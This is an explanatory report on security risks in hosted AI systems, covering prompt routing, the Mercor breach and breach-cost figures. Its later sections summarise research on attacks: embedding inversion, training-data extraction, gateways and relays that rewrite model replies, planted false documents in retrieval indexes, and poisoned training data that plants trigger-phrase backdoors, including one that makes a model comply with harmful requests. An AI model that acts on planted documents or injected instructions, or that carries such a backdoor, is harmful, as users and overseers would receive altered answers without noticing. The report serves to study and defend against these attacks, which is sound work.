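Rašić argues that this was not a security breach, because the system worked as designed and some providers broke their promises. That argument applies to providers that chose to keep data they had promised to discard. But intruders broke into the three hosts that Dragos identified, and could have taken the data even if those hosts had kept their promises. Under zero retention, a provider does not normally store a request after answering it, but it still has to receive and read the request, and an intruder can copy the request at that point.

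OpenRouter could restrict a marked request to providers that had promised not to keep data, but it could not see what those providers did with the request. It is now adapting Dragos's method to test providers continuously, and is checking whether they pass requests on to others. It will also require "appropriate assurances and validation" before restoring an endpoint's status. Regular tests could catch a provider that misuses bait but, like the Dragos study, would miss one that keeps prompts without using anything in them.

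### One prompt from laptop to model

Every company that handles a prompt on its way to a hosted model can see the whole prompt and answer (McDaniel, 2026, *Dragos Canary Study*). Encryption protects the prompt between companies, but each company decrypts it to do its work. For example, if a developer pastes an error message containing a database password into a coding assistant, and the assistant sends it through OpenRouter to a company that hosts an open-weight model, all three companies can see the password.

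| Step | Agreement or rule that applies | Technical control |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's laptop | The employer's policy on what staff may enter | Software that detects and blocks passwords before sending |
| Coding assistant | The employer's contract with the assistant's maker | Logging settings, and removal of secrets from logs |
| OpenRouter | OpenRouter's terms | Zero-retention setting and a list of permitted providers |
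| Undisclosed reseller, if there is one | None that the employer knows about | None directly, though canary tokens may reveal it |
| Model host | The host's data policy and its agreement with OpenRouter | The host's own logging, access and network controls |
| The host's cloud provider and other suppliers | Their contracts with the host | The host's encryption and separation of systems |

The employer directly controls only the first step and the settings it chooses at the next two. At OpenRouter, it can require zero retention for each request and exclude providers that may store data. Turning off training in the account settings is weaker, because it still allows providers that store prompts for other purposes. The employer can also name the hosts it accepts, as Rašić recommends, so that price alone does not determine where the prompt goes.

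A prompt may be forwarded beyond the named host. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes and found several hundred systems it could not identify. One seller was adding about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) of hidden text to every prompt, which could have influenced the answers. Using the model developer's own service removes the router and any resellers from the route. Dragos considers this the hosted option with the least exposure, but a break-in at the developer could still expose the data.

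McDaniel recommends removing secrets from prompts on the laptop, before any outside company receives them. McDaniel's employer, GitGuardian, sells software that does this, but the evidence supports the advice, since a password that has been removed from a prompt cannot be stolen from it. Removal works less well for other sensitive text, because software can recognize the format of an Amazon key but cannot easily tell that a paragraph describes an unannounced merger. The model may also need that paragraph to answer the question.

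If the password has already gone to a provider, the employer should replace it at once rather than wait for the provider to report a breach. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, told users of three of those models to treat any secret they had sent as exposed. An employer can also put its own canary tokens in some prompts, which may warn it of a breach before the provider does.

A company can avoid all these hosts by running the model itself. The cheapest complete machine Dragos lists for this costs $6,950, but Dragos thinks that for most teams self-hosting makes sense only for the most sensitive work. A company that self-hosts would also have to secure the inference server and decide whether to trust the model file it downloads.

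## The data AI systems hold and what its loss costs

A company that runs its own model doesn't have to send prompts to an outside host, but it has to protect everything the system stores. A backup can restore data that an attacker deletes or alters, but if the attacker copies the data, the owner can only try to make the copy less useful, and how far that is possible depends on the type of data.

| Data | What it may contain | What the owner can do after a theft | What the owner cannot undo |
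|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Provider keys, database passwords, agents' tokens | Revoke and replace them | Anything the thief did with them first |
| Prompts and transcripts | Questions, pasted documents, passwords, personal details | Replace the passwords and warn the people named | The disclosure of everything else |
| Retrieved documents and their vectors | Contracts, personnel files, medical notes | Warn the people concerned | The disclosure of the facts in them |
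| Training data | Customer records, examples written by experts | Warn the people concerned | The disclosure, and any advantage a competitor gains |
| Model weights | The model's abilities and sometimes parts of its training data | Release a better model | The thief's ability to run the old one |

An owner can revoke an exposed key, although Martin reported that LiteLLM failed to do so before the October attack. A stolen medical history has no equivalent remedy, because the diagnosis remains true and a thief could use it for blackmail many years later.

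A single transcript can contain data that stays sensitive for different lengths of time. An employee who asks an assistant to fix a program might paste in a password, a customer's home address and details of an unreleased product. The employer can change the password, and the product will eventually be public, but the customer may live at that address for decades. When chats were stolen through Fireworks, exposed credentials were the only part of the loss that anyone could reverse, and Notion told customers to replace any that the chats contained.

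A thief who copies model weights can run the model without paying and without the developer's safeguards. The developer cannot switch the copy off, although the copy loses value as better models appear. Theft matters little for open-weight models, which anyone can already download. But it is more serious for a company that has trained such a model further on its own records, because the weights may contain parts of those records.

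### Recovering text from embeddings

An assistant searches documents using vectors called embeddings. An attacker can sometimes turn an embedding back into the original words, although a company might think it safer to store or share than the text because it looks like a meaningless list of numbers.

Early attacks on text embeddings recovered only some of the words in a text, without their order, according to *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025). Vec2text, a method from 2023, can recover short texts word for word. Vec2text uses two language models, an "inverter" and a "corrector", according to *ctELM* (2026).

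Suppose an attacker has stolen the embedding of the sentence "The patient stopped taking lithium in March because of tremors." The inverter, trained on many pairs of texts and embeddings, makes a first guess, perhaps "The patient ended lithium treatment due to side effects." The attacker runs this guess through the embedding model the victim used and compares the result with the stolen embedding. The corrector then rewords the guess to bring its embedding closer to the stolen one. After enough rounds, the guess may match the original sentence.

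In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tested the vec2text attack on two commercial embedding models and an older open one. They used 800 texts in each of five categories, all between 60 and 80 characters long. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the attack recovered 47.4% of the health-related texts and 24.5% of the general instructions exactly, ignoring differences in capitalization and stray spaces. Recovery rates were lower for the other two models in every category, but they caution that a different attack might rank the models differently.

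These percentages don't measure how much private information an attacker would obtain. Some of the exact matches may have contained nothing sensitive, while an inexact guess could still name the right drug. The texts were also much shorter than the passages in a typical company's index, which often run to hundreds of words, and longer texts are harder to recover in full.

*Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) compares the known methods and finds that, besides the stolen embedding, all of them require either access to the embedding model or a set of leaked texts with their embeddings. Access is often easy to get, because anyone can buy it for a popular commercial model. Zero2Text, a 2026 method, needs no leaked texts or prior training. It uses an ordinary language model to propose sentences and the victim's embedding model to find which of them come closest to the stolen embedding.

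Companies can add random noise to embeddings before storing them, though too much noise makes searches less accurate. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes an attack that estimates the embedding without the noise and then reconstructs the text. A company that tests its noise only against ordinary vec2text may therefore overestimate how much protection the noise provides.

Many thieves will not need these methods, because document databases often store each passage next to its embedding so that the assistant can quote it. Inversion matters most when a company has kept only the embeddings or has given them to an outside supplier, believing they were anonymous. Inversion also means that a company that deletes a patient's notes but leaves the embeddings in a backup may not have deleted all of the information.

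### Recovering training data from a model

During training, a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. It can memorize some passages, meaning that it can continue them word for word. An attacker can exploit this by giving the model the beginning of a passage and asking it to continue.

*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which outsiders extracted hundreds of exact passages from a model, some of them rare and sensitive. Models memorize more as they get larger, and they are more likely to memorize text that is repeated in the training data. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of their training passages. These are averages for particular models and extraction methods, so they don't give the risk for any one document.

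*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes tests on models that companies offer to the public. The researchers gave a model a short extract from a book, then repeatedly asked it to continue without giving it any more of the text. They obtained long passages nearly identical to the book. The developers had not published their training data, but the researchers inferred that it included the book because such long matches were very unlikely to occur by chance.

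Shorter matches are weaker evidence. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) notes that a capable model can also reproduce text that was not in its training data, for example by copying it from the prompt. In one comparison, models reproduced such text about as often as text from their training data. The paper therefore proposes counting a passage as extracted only if the model gives it a higher probability than would be expected from similar passages outside the training data.

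If a company's chatbot reveals a customer's address, the fix depends on where the chatbot got it. If the address came from a retrieved document, the company can fix the permissions on that document. If the model memorized it, the company may have to retrain the model without the record, and it cannot change copies of the weights it has already given to others.

A model is less likely to memorize a customer's record, which may appear only once in its training data, than a popular book, which may appear many times. However, companies that train a model further on their own data often go through a small collection several times, which can have the same effect as duplicate copies.

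### Rating a system under FIPS 199

US federal agencies use FIPS 199, the NIST standard that defines confidentiality, integrity and availability, to rate the harm that a loss of each could cause. Private companies may use it too. A low rating means limited harm, such as a minor financial loss. A moderate rating means serious harm, which can include significant harm to people but not death or life-threatening injury. A high rating means severe or catastrophic harm, such as deaths or an organization's inability to carry out one of its main functions.

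NIST rates each of the three kinds of loss separately, and the highest rating for each kind governs. The table shows how a hospital might rate an assistant that answers visitors' questions and searches patients' records for staff.

| Information | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting hours and directions | Not applicable | Low | Low |
| Patients' records and their embeddings | Moderate | High | Moderate |
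| Staff conversations with the assistant | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Whole system | Moderate | High | Moderate |

In this example, integrity is rated high because a false entry about an allergy could kill a patient. Clayton State University's *FIPS 199* explains that the highest of the three ratings sets the system's overall level. The hospital therefore has to treat the whole assistant as a high-impact system. If the assistant had only answered questions about visiting hours, its overall level would have been low. Connecting it to the records raises the rating even if the model and software stay the same.

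FIPS 199 rates how severe a loss would be, but not how long it would last or how likely it is. A day-long outage at a hospital and the disclosure of a patient's records could both be rated moderate, although the disclosure is permanent. NIST tells agencies to combine the ratings with information about threats and weaknesses, since a high-impact system with strong defences may be a smaller risk than a moderate-impact one that is open to the internet.

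### Expected yearly loss

A company can combine likelihood and harm in a simple formula:

Expected yearly loss = P × (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ)

The expected yearly loss from a compromise is the chance that an attacker compromises the system in a given year, multiplied by the total losses that would follow. For an AI system, these losses might include charges for fraudulent use of the model, the cost of an investigation, lost customers, legal claims and harm to the people whose data the attacker took. If the chance is 2% and the losses would total $3 million, the expected loss is $60,000 a year.

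The formula treats every compromise as equally bad and assumes no more than one a year. A more detailed version would use a separate probability for each kind of attack. The result is also an average over many possible years. In this example, the company would lose nothing in most years and $3 million in a bad one, a loss that could put a small company out of business.

The company can reduce several of the losses by replacing a key quickly. For data that can't be revoked, it has to act before the theft, by lowering P or storing less. It also has to decide whose losses to include, because many of the people in its records are neither its customers nor its employees.

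### IBM's figures for breaches involving AI

The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, produces the most widely quoted estimates of breach costs in a yearly study sponsored by IBM (2026). The 2026 edition covers 602 organizations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, at an average cost of $4.99 million.

Incidents involving AI cost an average of $5.33 million, compared with $4.70 million for incidents that did not (Joos (2026), in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls*). Healthcare had the highest average breach cost of any industry for the 13th year in a row, at $6.64 million, down from $7.42 million a year earlier (Underhill (2026), in *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*). The healthcare figure includes breaches that did not involve AI.

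The $630,000 difference doesn't show that AI made the breaches more expensive. Companies that use a lot of AI may also be larger, hold more data or operate more often in the United States, where the average breach cost $11.5 million. Any of these could raise the average cost of incidents involving AI.

It is also unclear which incidents IBM counted. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a law firm's summary, puts attacks on AI models, training data or infrastructure at 21% of all breaches. If these alone averaged $5.33 million and the rest averaged $4.70 million, the overall average would have been about $4.83 million instead of $4.99 million. The costlier group therefore probably made up more than 21% of breaches. It may have included incidents involving "shadow AI" (AI tools that employees use without their employer's approval), which Baker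 Donelson puts at 43%.

Among organizations that reported an attack on their AI models or applications, 92% lacked proper access controls for AI. The figure in the previous edition was 97% (IBM, 2025). These percentages are consistent with the incidents in which attackers found gateways and servers without a working login, but they come without a comparable figure for companies that avoided an AI incident. If 92% of those companies also lacked proper access controls, the finding would not show whether the controls help.

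IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) states that only 40% of organizations in the study reported using access controls on AI models and data. If IBM defined these controls the same way for both figures, about half of the organizations without an AI incident lacked them, compared with 92% of those with one. This suggests that the controls may help. But companies that use little AI have less need for such controls and are less likely to suffer an AI incident. A company that has just had an incident may also judge its earlier controls more harshly.

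The same article gives an average cost of $6.07 million for "model inversion" attacks, in which someone reconstructs training data from a model's answers, and $5.89 million for prompt injection. Only about 126 organizations had any attack on their AI, and IBM divides these attacks into several types, so each average may rest on few cases.

The methods section of IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) gives further reasons for caution. Ponemon did not choose the organizations at random, so IBM warns against calculating margins of error. Interviewees estimated costs by marking a point on a scale, and Ponemon extrapolated some of the indirect costs. It also left out very small and very large breaches, and the largest breach in the cost calculation involved 113,620 records, far fewer than Capital One lost. If the 2026 edition used the same methods, its averages are of little use for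 estimating the cost of the worst breaches.

The study also cannot be used to estimate P, the chance of a compromise, because every organization in it had already suffered one. At most, a company can start with the average losses and adjust them for its own data.

IBM found that the most common causes of attacks on AI were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins (27%) and cloud misconfigurations (27%), which supports the comparison with the cloud. IBM sells security products, but the incidents that companies have disclosed themselves show the same weaknesses.

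### The Mercor breach

Mercor recruits engineers, lawyers, doctors and other specialists to help AI developers train their models. To recruit them, it collected a great deal of information about applicants.

The poisoned March release of LiteLLM gave an intruder access to some of Mercor's systems from March 24 to 30, 2026, according to Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to the specialists affected. The malicious packages were gone from PyPI within hours, but the intruder had about six days to download data. The letter describes LiteLLM as a "code scanning tool", which fits the scanner Trivy better.

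Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach* summarizes the law firm's April complaint against Mercor, which alleges that the attackers took about four terabytes of data. Most of it was video and identity checks, including recorded interviews and government IDs. Another 211 gigabytes contained applicants' records, such as résumés and Social Security numbers, and 939 gigabytes contained source code and internal data. The complaint also lists background checks, tax and bank details, and screenshots that monitoring software took on contractors' own computers. Mercor has confirmed that the intruder downloaded personal information, but the figures come from press reports cited in the complaint.

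Mercor (2026) said the breach affected sensitive information about "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million specialists, and that it had no evidence of fraud. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports a class action covering more than 40,000 people. Both could be accurate, since 40,000 is less than 1% of five million.

Mercor offered the people affected 24 months of free credit monitoring. This can warn them if someone takes out a loan in their name, but a Social Security number normally lasts for life, so a thief can wait until the monitoring ends. The monitoring also does little about the interview recordings. People can't replace their faces, and a criminal with a video of someone's face and voice and a copy of their passport could try to impersonate them.

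Mercor's customers were worried about losing different data. The instructions that AI developers give to specialists, and the answers they collect, can reveal how they train their models. Meta suspended its work with Mercor within days, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations. OpenAI continued its projects and said the breach had not affected its users' data, but it was checking whether the attackers had obtained its own datasets, according to Benzinga. Mercor later said the effect on customers was limited because many of them work on their own platforms (teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*). It has not said publicly which customers' training data the intruder took, if any.

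Meta eventually stopped using Mercor altogether. By late April, Mercor also faced at least seven class actions, according to *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* (Bindley, 2026). Beyond claims about the breach, the plaintiffs object to how Mercor monitored contractors and allege that it used their interviews to train AI without telling them clearly enough. Mercor denies the allegations.

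Investors seem to have been less concerned. In July, Mercor was telling them it could raise money at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation the previous October, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). The talks were at an early stage, and the valuation might have been higher without the breach. If Mercor had estimated its expected loss using only its own costs, it would have counted the legal fees, the credit monitoring and the loss of Meta's business, but not the time a contractor might spend, years later, disputing a loan that somebody else took out in their name.

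## When a compromised system informs decisions

The intruder at Mercor copied data, but someone who breaks into a running AI system may also be able to change its answers. Suppose a lender uses an AI assistant to assess loan applications. The assistant looks up the lender's rules, sends them and the application to a model, and recommends approval or refusal. An attacker could alter the application on its way to the model, the rules in the document index, the model itself, or the data its developer trained it on. The loan officer would still get a clear, well-written recommendation and might not notice the tampering.

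### Requests and replies changed at the gateway

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that a gateway holds the decrypted text of each request and reply while processing it. Whoever controls the gateway can therefore lower an applicant's stated income before the model reads it, or change "refuse" to "approve" in the model's reply. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* showed that an attacker who had taken over a LiteLLM gateway could rewrite replies in transit. The model's safety training does not prevent this, because the change happens after the model has answered.

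The attacker could also change where the text goes without altering it. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that routing settings can send live traffic to a different version of a model without any change to a model file. Loan applications could then go to a less accurate model.

In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether users would notice if a relay between AI agents and models made small changes to the models' replies. In one test, coding agents fixed real bugs in Django, a web framework. In 69% of cases, the altered code passed the project's public tests but failed a hidden security check. In a test of general-purpose agents, the relay misdirected the agent on 89.1% of tasks while the user's own task still finished normally. Prompt injection succeeded on 42.6% of tasks. The researchers controlled the relay, so these figures show what a dishonest relay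 could do, not how often such tampering happens.

*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) examined 28 paid and 400 free relays, which are services that forward requests to AI models, and found that nine inserted malicious code into replies. Two used triggers to avoid detection, so a customer who tried such a service a few times might have seen nothing wrong. The researchers bought the paid services from online marketplaces and shops and found the free ones in public communities, so the rate of about 2% is weak evidence about gateways that companies run themselves.

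Luo and colleagues propose that model providers sign the instructions in a reply that an agent would carry out. A small program on the user's computer would check the signature before the agent acted. In their tests, the scheme rejected every altered reply and no genuine ones, and added 0.0167% to the response time. It works only if providers adopt it. The basic version also would not protect a written recommendation to a loan officer, since it signs only the instructions for agents.

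### False documents in the search index

An attacker can influence an assistant's answers without controlling the gateway by adding a document to its index. The document has to rank high enough in the search for the assistant to retrieve it, and the model then has to treat it as true. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) notes that web crawling, user uploads and automated imports can all let outsiders add documents. A stolen database password might also let them do this.

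In an early experiment, *PoisonedRAG* (2024), researchers added five false texts for each target question to a collection of about 2.7 million. The system gave the researchers' chosen answer 97% of the time. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used only one document per question and presented the false claim as a recent correction. In one example, the question is who played Mr. Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*. The document says that earlier cast lists named Greg Wise, but claims that newly catalogued contracts show it was Hugh Grant.

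This attack succeeded on 61% to 91% of questions, depending on the question set and the model. But all four models were small, and the researchers searched only part of each collection. For one question set, the index held at most 127 genuine passages instead of 2.7 million, which made the false document much easier to find.

More capable models resist these attacks somewhat better. In *DenialRAG* (2026), all five attacks tested worked less well on leading models than on cheaper ones. But progress was uneven, and the paper's own attack succeeded 52.3% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-4o, 69.3% on the later GPT-5.2 and 39.7% on GPT-5.5. Stronger models may do better because they can compare a document with what they learned in training. That would not help much with a lender's internal rules, which were probably not in the training data, so a false notice that the minimum income changed in March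 would look like any other update.

Filters can block many false documents. With GPT-4o and one set of questions, the defence in *ShieldRAG* (2026) cut the success rates of three attacks to 0–2%, and the system answered at least 92% of questions correctly. With a smaller model and five false documents of mixed types per question, attacks succeeded 5% of the time and correct answers fell to 77%. *Factual Yet One-Sided* notes that many defences look for factual errors, so they can miss a set of documents that are all true but favour one side.

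*Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists several studies in which altered medical sources misled systems designed to support clinical decisions.

### Replaced models and poisoned training data

An attacker who can write to a company's model storage can replace a model, as Unit 42 did in its test of Vertex AI. A checksum recorded beforehand would reveal the swap, but not tampering during training. Cesarano and Monperrus observe that an attacker inside a developer's training cluster could produce a poisoned model with a valid provenance attestation, because the attestation comes from the compromised environment.

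Attackers can also plant false text where developers will collect training data, such as on the public web. In a *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues (2025) simulated this by adding AI-generated medical misinformation to the Pile, a popular public collection of training text, and training models on the result. According to NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital system, corrupting 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of harmful medical answers.

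That share is one million tokens in every 100 billion. For vaccines, the researchers needed about 2,000 fake articles, which cost $5 to generate and raised the amount of harmful content by 4.8%. Standard medical tests did not detect the poisoned models, but checking each answer against a database of known medical relationships caught 91.9% of the harmful content.

An attacker may need a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents rather than a fixed percentage of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a model), and gave larger models more training data, as is normal. They mixed 100, 250 or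 500 poisoned documents into the data.

Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and a stretch of gibberish. If the attack worked, the model would write gibberish whenever its input contained the phrase and behave normally otherwise. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the effect.

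The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. They trained a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples they needed.

The results undermine the assumption that a huge training set is safe because a few bad documents get lost in it, but they do not show that anyone can poison a commercial model with 250 web pages. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and a subtle bias against some borrowers might take more examples. The researchers did not test whether a trigger planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

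A hospital or lender is more likely to fine-tune a model than to train one from scratch. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on poisoned answers to questions about real patients' notes. This cut recommendations of vaccination from 88% of cases to 20% and raised recommendations of dangerous drug combinations from 1% to 60%. The attack needed many poisoned examples, so an attacker would have to control much of the fine-tuning data.

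The same researchers got similar results by adding malicious instructions to the prompt. Vaccine recommendations fell to 6%, and recommendations of dangerous drug combinations rose to 61%. Someone who controls a gateway could add such instructions to every request without changing the training data or the model.

### Why nobody notices

Cesarano and Monperrus contrast AI systems with ordinary software, which tends to fail visibly. When two ordinary programs become incompatible, one usually stops with an error message. An AI system with the wrong document index or a changed model keeps returning plausible answers, and monitoring of speed and errors shows nothing unusual. They give the example of GPT-4, whose accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. This was not an attack, but without a public list of changes, customers had no more warning than they would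 have had of one.

Standard tests offer little protection because they rarely include the questions an attacker has targeted. The GPT-4o model that Yang and colleagues trained to recommend dangerous drug combinations scored 80.2% on a widely used medical exam, compared with 80.8% for a version trained on clean examples. A hospital that compared only these scores would have had no reason to reject the poisoned model.

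A compromised model can hide other attacks. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) demonstrates a poisoned model that misclassifies security alerts. A company that relied on such a model to sort its alerts might not investigate an alert about a real attack.

The errors can also look like errors an organization already expects. A lender knows that some borrowers will default, and may take years to learn that a particular loan was a mistake. If the assistant wrongly refuses someone, the lender may never find out, because it never sees whether that person would have repaid.

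Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, estimate that hospitals would commonly take 6 to 12 months to detect poisoned data. In one of their hypothetical cases, an insider adds 250 altered images to a million that a developer uses to train a radiology model. The model begins to miss early lung cancers in certain groups of patients. Staff mistake the pattern for a known health inequality, and researchers discover the cause only years later. In a system that allocates donor organs, they estimate that detection would take three to five years. These figures are informed guesses based on a review of 41 studies and their own scenarios.

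A compromised system informs more decisions each day it stays in use. One that handles 400 loan applications a day will have handled 40,000 after 100 days. If the lender trains a new model on its past decisions, the errors may also outlast the original break-in.

A company can limit the damage by recording which model, documents and settings produced each answer. It could then review only the decisions made during the compromise. Abtahi and colleagues suggest giving the same case to several different models and having people examine the disagreements, though nobody has tested their version in a hospital. Comparing models would not detect a gateway that sent the same altered application to all of them.

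### No known case of altered decisions

No breach of AI infrastructure appears to be publicly known to have changed consequential decisions, such as diagnoses or loans. Abtahi and colleagues call their own scenarios "threat modeling projections, not documented incidents". The nearest real examples are the nine services that inserted malicious code into replies and the seller that Dragos caught adding hidden text to prompts. Neither study showed that the tampering affected anyone's medical care or finances.

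The attackers in Microsoft's LiteLLM case may have had enough access to change models' answers, but Microsoft reported only stolen credentials and cryptocurrency mining. Those are easier ways to make money than altering a lender's decisions, which would be profitable only if the attacker also applied for loans, sold approvals or demanded a ransom.

Such attacks may also have happened unnoticed, since a false answer leaves fewer traces than a cryptocurrency miner or a stolen key. The lack of known cases is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be for stolen keys, but it still suggests that a company should not assume every break-in will lead to altered decisions.

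### An invented example: one flaw at three companies

Suppose three companies run the same gateway with the same flaw, and each has a 5% chance of being compromised in a given year. The first uses the gateway for a writing assistant, the second for a hospital tool that summarizes patients' records, and the third for loan decisions. The 5% figure is invented.

In each case, the attacker steals $0.2 million worth of model usage. The hospital also loses $8 million because the attacker copies patients' records. At the lender, the attacker changes some of the answers. By the time the lender notices, it has made 40,000 decisions, of which 800 are wrong. Each wrong decision costs it $5,000. It cannot tell which ones are wrong, so it has to review all 40,000 at $50 each.

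| | Writing assistant | Hospital summarizer | Lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen usage | $0.2 million | $0.2 million | $0.2 million |
| Exposed records | None | $8 million | None |
| Wrong decisions | None | None | $4 million |
| Review of all decisions | None | None | $2 million |
| Total loss if compromised | $0.2 million | $8.2 million | $6.2 million |
| Expected yearly loss (5% of the total) | $10,000 | $410,000 | $310,000 |

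The flaw costs the hospital 41 times as much as the writing company, and the lender 31 times as much, although all three have the same software and the same chance of a break-in. A company that ranked the flaw only by technical severity would give it the same priority in all three cases.

The lender's figure depends heavily on how quickly it notices. Each decision made during the compromise costs it an average of $150, made up of $50 for the review and a 2% chance of a $5,000 error. If N is the number of decisions before discovery, then:

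Lender's expected yearly loss = 5% × ($200,000 + $150 × N)

If the lender takes twice as long to notice, N rises to 80,000 decisions, of which 1,600 are wrong. The total loss is then $12.2 million and the expected yearly loss is $610,000, well above the hospital's. If it notices in half the time, the expected yearly loss falls to $160,000. At 400 decisions a day, each extra day of an actual compromise costs the lender $60,000.

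Quick detection helps the hospital less, because an attacker may need only a few hours to copy the records. The hospital might therefore do better to spend extra money on preventing break-ins, and the lender on regularly checking past decisions.

The example is simpler than real life. A lender also holds private records, and a hospital summary that leaves out an allergy could lead to a wrong treatment. The least certain part of the example is the assumption that an attacker would bother to alter loan decisions, because no cases are known.

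### Harms that are hard to price

The $5,000 in the example is what a wrong decision costs the lender. An applicant who is wrongly refused might lose the chance to buy a home, and correcting the decision six months later will not help if someone else has bought it. The lender's total also gives more weight to errors on large loans. Wrongly refusing a $2,000 loan may barely affect its accounts, even if the applicant needed the money to repair the car they drive to work.

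The total does not show who suffered the errors. It could be the same whether the 800 decisions were spread randomly among applicants or were all refusals in one neighbourhood or ethnic group, but the harm would be different. An attacker could choose the victims, and the lender would have to compare results between groups to find out whether the errors were concentrated in one of them.

Medical errors are even harder to express in dollars. A legal settlement after a death reflects the law and the family's claim, and it cannot undo the loss. FIPS 199 impact ratings handle this better than an average cost does, because a possible death is enough to make the rating high. A hospital can use the formula to compare security budgets and still rule out some risks regardless of cost.

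### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's 2024 AI Act classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including assessing whether an individual is creditworthy. The lender's system in the example would be high-risk if the lender operated in the EU and lent to individuals. The hospital's tool might be high-risk if it counted as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. The writing assistant normally would not be high-risk.

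Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be resilient against outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change the system's use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. A flawed gateway could fall under the general resilience requirement if the developer supplies it as part of the system. It is less clear whether the requirement covers a gateway that the customer adds.

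The Act does not prescribe particular controls, since the protection has to suit the circumstances and the risks. Article 15 also sets no deadline for detecting an attack. Organizations that use high-risk systems generally have to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. If Abtahi and colleagues' estimates are right, some attacks would last longer than that, and a hospital that kept its logs for only six months might no longer be able to identify the first patients affected.

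These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026 for uses such as credit assessment, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the first date to December 2, 2027 and the second to August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Separate digital security rules have applied to banks in the EU since January 2025.

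## Which cloud defences carry over to AI

The AI Act leaves companies to choose their own security controls, and most of the available controls come from cloud computing. Security specialists disagree about how much of an AI system these controls can protect.

### The dispute

One view is that an AI system is mainly another cloud workload, so a company that controls who can log in, segments its network and installs updates promptly will stop most attacks, whatever the software does.

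Palo Alto Networks' *Where Cloud Security Stands Today and Where AI Breaks It* (2025) comes close to saying that AI security is mainly cloud security. It describes the cloud infrastructure that hosts AI as a critical target and attributes the risk to familiar weaknesses. In a survey of more than 2,800 security leaders and practitioners, 53% named lax control of accounts and permissions as a top challenge in protecting data, and 28% called unrestricted network access between cloud workloads a growing threat. Palo Alto Networks adds that nearly every AI threat, including tampered models, stolen tokens and prompt injection, involves an API, which cloud security teams already know how to protect.

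Palo Alto Networks sells cloud security, and the article ends by promoting the company's platform. MSSP Alert attributes the article's words to a senior product marketing manager. But government agencies with no product to sell have said something similar. SecurityWeek's *Five Eyes Agencies Release New AI Security Guidance* quotes advice from the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand that "AI systems are software systems". They recommended strict access controls, regular updates, logging and secure settings, along with some measures specific to AI, such as monitoring the model's behaviour.

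The incidents of 2025 and 2026 are the strongest evidence for this view. Most of the attackers exploited missing logins, known software flaws or keys with too much access, and they rarely needed to know how a language model works.

In CyberScoop's *AI security's 'Great Wall' problem*, David Schwed agrees that every company needs identity controls, monitoring and a plan for responding to attacks, but calls it "a comforting simplification" to think that securing the hosting layer solves most of the problem. Schwed compares this to the Great Wall of China, which held in 1644 until the general guarding one of its gates let the Manchu army through. An AI system has many similar points of entry, because it depends on outside code, plug-ins and training data, on agents that act on what they read, and on the people who can change any of these. An attacker who deceives or pressures one of those people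 doesn't have to defeat the cloud controls.

Schwed is chief operating officer of SVRN, which builds decentralized AI systems and promises users control over their own data and computing. Such a company benefits if customers doubt that securing a large cloud platform is enough.

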